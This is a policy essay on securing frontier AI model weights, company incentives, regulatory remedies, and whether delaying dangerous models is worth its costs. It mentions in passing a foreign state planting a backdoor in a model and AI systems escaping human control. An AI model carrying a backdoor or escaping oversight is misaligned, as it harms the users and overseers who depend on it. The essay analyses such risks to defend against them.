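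OpenAI's written promise is stronger on timing. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. But Nevo criticised the framework in 2025 for not committing OpenAI to any specific security measures for models that could make biological attacks more likely. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In late September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for a structured safety argument before each major training run, but the company was still working on a framework to make this routine.

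Google DeepMind also ties its safeguards to capability levels. Nevo noted in 2025 that the company planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes a later version of the company's policy, 3.0, which covers weapons, hacking, manipulation, AI research and models that pursue the wrong goals. METR counts DeepMind among the eight companies, out of twelve with published policies, that set conditions for halting development. A halt could cover the time before the needed protection was ready, if the company carried it out, but it would not make that protection ready sooner.

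A better policy would let a company wait for a threshold before doing fast work, such as tightening filters or login rules. For slow work on sites, chips and vetting, the company would promise to finish each step by a fixed date, whatever its latest tests show.

### Why companies spend too little

Companies have good reasons to protect models that cost billions of dollars to develop, and those reasons may be enough to get them to SL3. They have less incentive to reach SL5, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in an American model for use in a war. The backdoor would not reduce the company's profits in peacetime.

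Suppose better security would cost a company $2 billion a year and cut the yearly chance of theft from 30% to 7%. If a theft would cost the company $5 billion, the security would save it an average of $1.15 billion a year, so the company would lose money by paying for the security. If the theft would also do $50 billion of harm to others, the total saving would average about $12.7 billion a year, or about six times the cost.

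Competition makes underinvestment in security worse. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), notes that a company may have less reason to invest if it thinks its competitors are not doing so. Security takes money and engineers away from the next model, and customers can't easily tell which companies are more secure.

One company's security also achieves less if another company has an equally capable model. If two such companies each have a 30% yearly chance of losing their weights, the chance that at least one does is 51%. If only one company cuts its risk to 7%, that chance is still 35%. If both do, it falls to about 14%. This supports Anthropic's argument that protection has to be industry-wide, but it doesn't excuse a company with a clear lead. Until another company has a comparable model, the leader's security determines whether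 a thief can get one.

### Ways to make security pay

Mitch and colleagues compared four approaches, drawing on American security rules in other industries and interviews with 17 people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. They had to rate the approaches by judgement, since nobody has tried them on frontier AI. Nevo advised on the study, so his support for government action is not independent evidence for it. The comparison did not include the last two remedies in the table.

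| Remedy | How it would work | Security achieved, per Mitch and colleagues | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards and cooperation | Companies choose their own measures, with government advice and intelligence | Low | Careless companies can ignore it |
| Industry certification | Outside auditors check companies that join, and a public register lists those that pass | Medium-low | Weak standards may be the price of wide membership |
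| Procurement conditions | Only approved developers can sell to the federal government | Medium | A company can give up federal sales |
| Legal mandate | A regulator inspects and tests companies, and can fine them or suspend their operations | High | Heavy costs for companies, and a new law to pass |
| Liability | Companies pay for harm that follows from poor security | Not rated | Victims may never learn that a theft occurred |
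| Government-built facilities | The government owns secure data centres and runs them with companies | Not rated | Large public cost, and a concentrated target |

The federal government can set procurement conditions without a new law, and already does so for cloud services. These conditions would influence companies that depend on defence contracts more than those with mostly private customers. A mandate better addresses the race between companies because competitors have to bear similar costs. It is also the only one of the four rated approaches that Mitch and colleagues expect to defend against states. They warn that strict rules could shut out smaller firms or help foreign competitors, so a mandate should apply only to developers of the most dangerous models.

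A law cannot speed up the physical steps of construction, such as waiting for concrete to set. If a law passed in 2027 demanded SL5 immediately, companies would have to break it or stop work. The law could instead set early deadlines for site plans, vetting rules and chip orders, and a later deadline for full protection.

Liability would give companies a reason to care about harm to others, but victims would have to prove that an attacker used stolen weights, and the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Compulsory insurance would help pay for damage that large, and insurers would want to inspect a company's defences before selling it cover. They would struggle to set a price, though, because there is almost no record of past losses.

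Government-built facilities would address the long lead time most directly, because construction could begin before companies agreed to use them. Nevo proposes that the Defense or Energy Department lead the work. The government would own the full-scale facilities and run them with companies, much as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories. He thinks a highly secure AI data centre is unlikely without government support.

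The leading companies could afford much of the cost. $20 billion over four years is $5 billion a year, about an eighth of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure. Public money is easier to justify for protection that mainly benefits other people, and for things only a government can provide, such as intelligence files and testers who know how foreign spies work. A fair division would have companies pay for security up to SL4 and share the extra cost of SL5 with the public. The government could recover some of its share by charging for use of the facilities.

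### Rules in force and proposals in late 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how they secure unreleased weights, but the law sets no minimum level of protection, so a company can comply by keeping fairly modest promises. New York's RAISE Act also requires published safety frameworks.

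The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company plans to comply with both the Californian law and the EU's code of practice, but none of these rules requires SL5.

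Companies are now asking for more regulation. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to require developers, the services that run their models, and even users to secure the systems they control. OpenAI has an interest in such rules because they would also bind its competitors, but they could work for the same reason. Anthropic planned to publish a proposal on giving independent evaluators deeper access to companies by 15 December, and another on controlling the pace of AI development by mid-January 2027.

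### How to recognise real preparation

Published policies and large security budgets are weak evidence of security, because a company can have both without a secure building. An outsider should look for commitments that are hard to fake or reverse, such as a purchased site with plans for shielded rooms, a contract with a chip vendor to add specific protections, and vetting of guards and technicians that begins long before the site opens. Some of this has to stay secret, but a company could let a regulator or independent auditor confirm it.

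Dated goals are also useful if the company reports when it misses them. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that the company planned to build a small prototype of its research environment under extreme security, including physical protections. It originally aimed to finish an inventory of the parts needed, with cost and time estimates, by 15 May 2026. On 5 May it moved the deadline to 30 September to free up staff for more general security improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

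By October, Anthropic had built the prototype, tested how much it would slow researchers down, and examined the systems that would take longest to change. It had begun using some of the controls in its real systems and planned to run finished models in isolated environments. However, it had not focused on physical protections, and it added data centre security to its public goals only that month. Those goals call for a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 2027, but outsiders can't see the full list. This is good evidence that Anthropic has been preparing to secure its software, but much weaker evidence that it has been preparing to secure its buildings, which take longer.

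Independent testing would show more than a company's own progress reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. A similar arrangement to test whether model weights can be stolen would need testers with intelligence experience, permission to attack the buildings and staff as well as the software, and the right to publish whether they got the weights out.

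## Whether delay is worth its costs

Restricting AI burdens many people who would never misuse it. Researchers lose access to models, customers give up privacy, and whole countries can lose a service overnight. These losses are easier to justify if the delay is short and defenders use it well.

### Toner's argument

Toner wrote *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* partly in reply to *Superintelligence Strategy*. She sets out the reasoning she opposes in five steps:

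1. AI is getting much better at programming and scientific research.
2. Strong enough abilities could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen.
3. Enough people want to cause such harm that some will try.
4. Society can't reliably stop them, and a single attack could kill thousands or even millions of people.
5. The only solution is therefore to prevent widespread access to these models.

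Toner broadly accepts the argument but not its conclusion. Toner objects that as a given capability gets cheaper to reproduce, continuing to deny it to terrorists requires a government to intrude on more and more innocent people, with less and less effect. This objection applies only to lasting denial. Toner supports delays of a year or two, which mainly affect large developers.

Toner would instead use the adaptation buffer to make society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from attacks. Earlier warning lengthens the buffer, so she welcomes trials in which developers compare how well people do parts of a dangerous task with and without a model's help. She thought models were already close enough to helping novices make known pathogens that defenders should start preparing.

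She admits that this could fail if several dangers arrive within a few years or if the defences take too long to build. Her argument also covers only misuse by people, and she is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more sceptical of restrictions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that nonproliferation can gain a few months at most, and that governments seeking a longer delay would need ever stronger powers. Governments might begin by licensing models, then restrict open weights, and then limit the movement of researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan want supporters of nonproliferation to say in advance where they would stop. They also warn that a country relying on nonproliferation alone would be badly exposed if someone found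 a much cheaper way to train models.

### What supporters of nonproliferation reply

Adaptation works only if defenders can keep up with attackers. *How powerful AIs get cheap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the history of encryption to explain why they might not. The US government dominated encryption while the necessary machines cost up to millions of dollars, and lost control as personal computers became cheap. That loss of control turned out well because encryption mostly protects people, but it would have been a disaster if cheap computers had made codes easier to break than to strengthen. The essay predicts that advanced AI will favour attackers, because many people could use it to design cheap weapons of mass destruction.

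Kapoor and Narayanan also cite encryption, as an example of restrictions that governments were right to abandon. The two accounts of the history are compatible, but they lead to different conclusions because one side thinks AI will mostly help attackers and the other thinks defenders can keep up.

The value of delay probably differs between hacking and biology. Software companies can find and fix flaws in their own code before an attacker sees it. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools for finding flaws have been free for years and are now a standard part of defence. In biology, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that attacks are cheaper and quicker to prepare than defences. AI can supply the knowledge that attackers mostly lack, but not the factories and equipment that defenders mostly lack. The case for denying access is therefore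 much stronger for biology.

Even if denial is necessary, it may not be possible. *How powerful AIs get cheap* itself expects that training a model that can give expert scientific advice will cost only a few million dollars by the end of the 2030s. Its author hopes that the United States and China will jointly prevent this, as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons. Such an agreement might add years of delay, but it would take years to reach, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller projects.

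The two sides are closer in practice than their slogans suggest. Toner finds that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two, stop China from stealing American models and give defenders time to prepare, and she wants much the same. Open weights remain the hardest case. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* favours light regulation in general but accepts stricter limits before a developer publishes the weights of a model that could cause a catastrophe. This seems the best compromise because it applies the strictest rule only to decisions that no one can reverse.

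### Using the time: hospital computers

A software company can often repair a flaw within weeks. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, suggest that companies such as Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, may have needed only a few weeks of early access to Mythos. But their customers also have to install the repairs.

In March 2017 Microsoft published a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to spread around the world and disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England. Many hospitals had not used those two months to protect themselves. Britain's National Audit Office found that every infected health organisation had been running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows.

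Hospitals have good reasons to be slow to install updates, because an update can stop a scanner from working or make patient records unavailable. To prepare properly, a hospital has to list its machines, test each update on a copy of its systems, install it, and isolate any machine it can't update. A well-run hospital might do this in six months, but all the hospitals in a country would probably need several years.

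Software makers have to write the fixes and hospital staff have to install them, but many hospitals can't afford enough skilled people. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) therefore recommend that governments pay for engineers to work inside hospitals and utilities. They note that ARPA-H, an American health research agency, is already spending more than $40 million on automated tools to find and repair flaws in hospital systems. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* also recommends that Congress fund repairs by important non-profit organisations.

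Other software defences take longer. Fist and colleagues propose a three-year national effort to find and fix flaws in open-source code, and a project to rewrite hundreds of millions of lines of it in a safer programming language before 2030. Mythos-level models will probably be widely available long before either is finished.

### The August 2026 letter

On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations warned of a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. In OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, they urged every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses as urgently as if it were under attack. They wanted governments to fund defence, starting with essential services that lack money or staff, and AI companies to give defenders models, training and practical help.

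*Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the signatories expected to have only months to prepare, but made no commitments and set no deadlines. Many of them sell AI or security services, so they would profit from the spending they recommend. Their estimate is still credible because it fits the measured lag of open models, and because the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had also told executives in June to act in "months, not years" (Aspen Digital, *Beyond Model Restrictions*).

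Governments have been slow to fund resilience. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the agency that helps protect American infrastructure from hackers. Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions are politically easier because a president can impose them on a few companies, while resilience requires Congress, several agencies and thousands of local organisations to work together.

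### Using the time: preparing for a pandemic

Suppose AI makes it easier to create a new respiratory virus. Until a vaccine is ready, close-fitting masks called N95 respirators could protect hospital staff and other essential workers. In March 2020, American health officials said the national stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion respirators the country might need in a severe pandemic. 3M, a leading manufacturer, was then making about 1.1 billion a year worldwide, so at that rate it would have needed more than three years to make 3.5 billion.

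A government could buy the respirators gradually before an emergency. Congress would have to provide the money, manufacturers would have to expand their factories, and health agencies would have to store the respirators and replace them as they expired. Fist and colleagues recommend doing this. They also recommend keeping factories ready to make vaccines and spending $80 million a year on a network that looks for new pathogens in travellers, wastewater and clinics.

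Even writing rules can take a long time. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers and refuse to produce dangerous sequences. In May 2025 an executive order called for revised American rules on this screening within 90 days. In August 2026 Fist and colleagues were still asking the White House science office to issue them.

If filling the stockpile takes 38 months, and open models trail the frontier by at most ten months, buying must start at least 28 months before the first dangerous model appears. Some biological defences must therefore start as early as security against states, because both require factories and physical goods that take years to arrange. Toner's strategy depends on starting these defences early, or on a delay much longer than open models now allow.

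### The costs and how to reduce them

A developer that restricts a model to selected partners gains an advantage over everyone else and chooses who shares that advantage. Licences and export controls give some of this power to officials instead. The Stimson Center warns that a government could use safety rules to punish companies it dislikes. The June order on Anthropic's models raised suspicions of such punishment because the company had recently clashed with the administration over military use of Claude.

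Clear rules would reduce this danger. A government could publish its criteria, let companies appeal, and end each restriction after six months unless officials justified renewing it. It should prepare these procedures before a crisis. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect that if it doesn't, the military and intelligence agencies would take over and might decide in secret. But even good procedures would not stop a developer from using its own unreleased models to gain power.

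*How powerful AIs get cheap* accepts that the state must control the most powerful systems and proposes dividing authority over them among many people, as in the nuclear chain of command. That chain of command is a weak precedent, since an American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent.

Independent research suffers when developers withhold weights, hide a model's reasoning or block risky questions. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that restricted access made it hard to check Anthropic's claims about Mythos. Hidden safeguards do more damage, but Anthropic apologised for those in Fable 5 and made them visible within two days of launch, so this problem was easy to fix. Developers could also give outside researchers special access, but an independent body should choose who gets it, because a company may prefer to exclude its critics. Some experiments would still require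 the weights.

Allies lose access mainly through export controls and through partner programmes made up mostly of American companies. The Stimson Center expects some countries to choose Chinese AI if they can't rely on American AI. Governments could base access on a customer's purpose and security instead of nationality, and agree in advance which essential services would keep access in an emergency. OpenAI has proposed extending its programme for vetted cyber defenders to allied democracies. Chip controls are harder to relax safely, because Washington can't take back a chip once it has been exported.

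Developers monitor customers when they check identities and look for misuse and distillation. They also monitor staff to protect model weights and research secrets, which at the highest levels can include asking about relatives and money. A developer could ask for identification only before allowing the riskiest uses, let software do the first screening, and delete records after a short fixed period. It could limit the strictest staff checks to people who can access the weights, and keep the results from managers who decide on pay and promotion. Some intrusion would remain, because finding a spy or someone copying a model requires examining honest people too.

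### Securing weights and denying access

Protecting a model's weights restricts the public much less than denying access does, because a developer can guard the weights closely and still sell millions of people access to the model.

Kapoor and Narayanan consider a government measure more extraordinary if it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A legal requirement to secure model weights acts on predicted harm, but it mostly makes companies protect their own property, and a legislature can pass it in the ordinary way. The June order arguably met all three criteria.

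The advantage is smaller at the highest security levels. Strict limits on outgoing data could reduce the number of customers a model can serve, expensive buildings could drive out smaller developers, and background checks could exclude foreign researchers. Good security also makes it easier for a company to keep a powerful model to itself. A government that helps pay for security could reduce that risk by requiring the developer to offer the model to outside researchers and defenders.

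Weight security also can't replace limits on access, because it doesn't stop criminals from misusing the public service and is useless once a developer publishes the weights.

### A simple comparison of costs and benefits

The value of delaying a dangerous model's wide availability by a year is

V = H + R − B

where H is the harm avoided in that year, R is the lasting gain from defences built because of the delay, and B is the value of the benefits that users forgo.

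Let p be the extra chance of a major attack in any year when the model is widely available, and d the damage from the attack. Then H = p × d. If the new defences reduce that risk by a share s for Y years after the delay, then R = s × Y × p × d, which gives

V = p × d × (1 + s × Y) − B

Suppose the extra chance of an attack is 1% a year, the damage would be $1 trillion, and the defences reduce the risk by 10% for ten years. Suppose also that users forgo $15 billion in benefits. H and R are then $10 billion each, so the delay is worth a net $5 billion. These numbers are only illustrative.

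| Change to the example | Value of the delay |
|---|---|
| None | $5 billion |
| Chance of an attack is 0.1% | −$13 billion |
| Chance of an attack is 5% | $85 billion |
| Defenders do nothing lasting | −$5 billion |
| Defences reduce the risk by 20% | $15 billion |
| Users forgo only $5 billion | $15 billion |
| Users forgo $50 billion | −$30 billion |

The result depends most on the chance of an attack, because it affects both H and R and is extremely uncertain. Successful biological attacks are very rare. David Manheim, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, explains that "most people don't want to do terrorism". Those who do usually lack the skill. *How powerful AIs get cheap* gives the example of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which spent millions of dollars on anthrax without realising that its strain was harmless.

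Expert advice from an AI model might have prevented that mistake. Fist and colleagues acknowledge that AI had not measurably helped novices with biological weapons work as of mid-2025, but models have improved since. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that developers and government testing institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern. Planners still can't get a reliable figure for p from this evidence, so better tests of what models add to an attacker's abilities would be very useful.

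The value of a delay also depends on what defenders do with the year. In the example, a delay is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 0.75%, but that threshold doubles to 1.5% if defenders build nothing lasting. Ee and Kraprayoon compare a wasted delay to China's zero-Covid policy, which held back the virus for about two years. Too few vulnerable older people were vaccinated in that time, and many died when the policy ended.

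R should include only defences that would not exist without the delay. If a hospital would finish its repairs on the same date with or without the delay, the delay shortens its exposure by a year, which is already included in H. R is larger if defenders get early access to the model, or if they would otherwise face so many attacks that they had no time to prepare.

The benefits lost through delay are also hard to estimate. Özcan and colleagues cite a study's estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. Delaying one AI model for a year would cost far less than losing all such software, especially if vetted users could still use the model and everyone else had slightly older ones.

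Weight security does well in this comparison because users keep their access. If it costs $2 billion a year, as in the earlier example, it needs to remove only a tenth of the risk that a full delay would remove to justify that cost.

The formula leaves out concentrated power, which has no obvious dollar value. But a planner can treat it like the risk of an attack, as a small chance of a very large loss. If a year of restrictions added a 0.5% chance of an abuse of power that did $1 trillion of damage, the expected loss would be $5 billion, which would cancel the gain in the original example.
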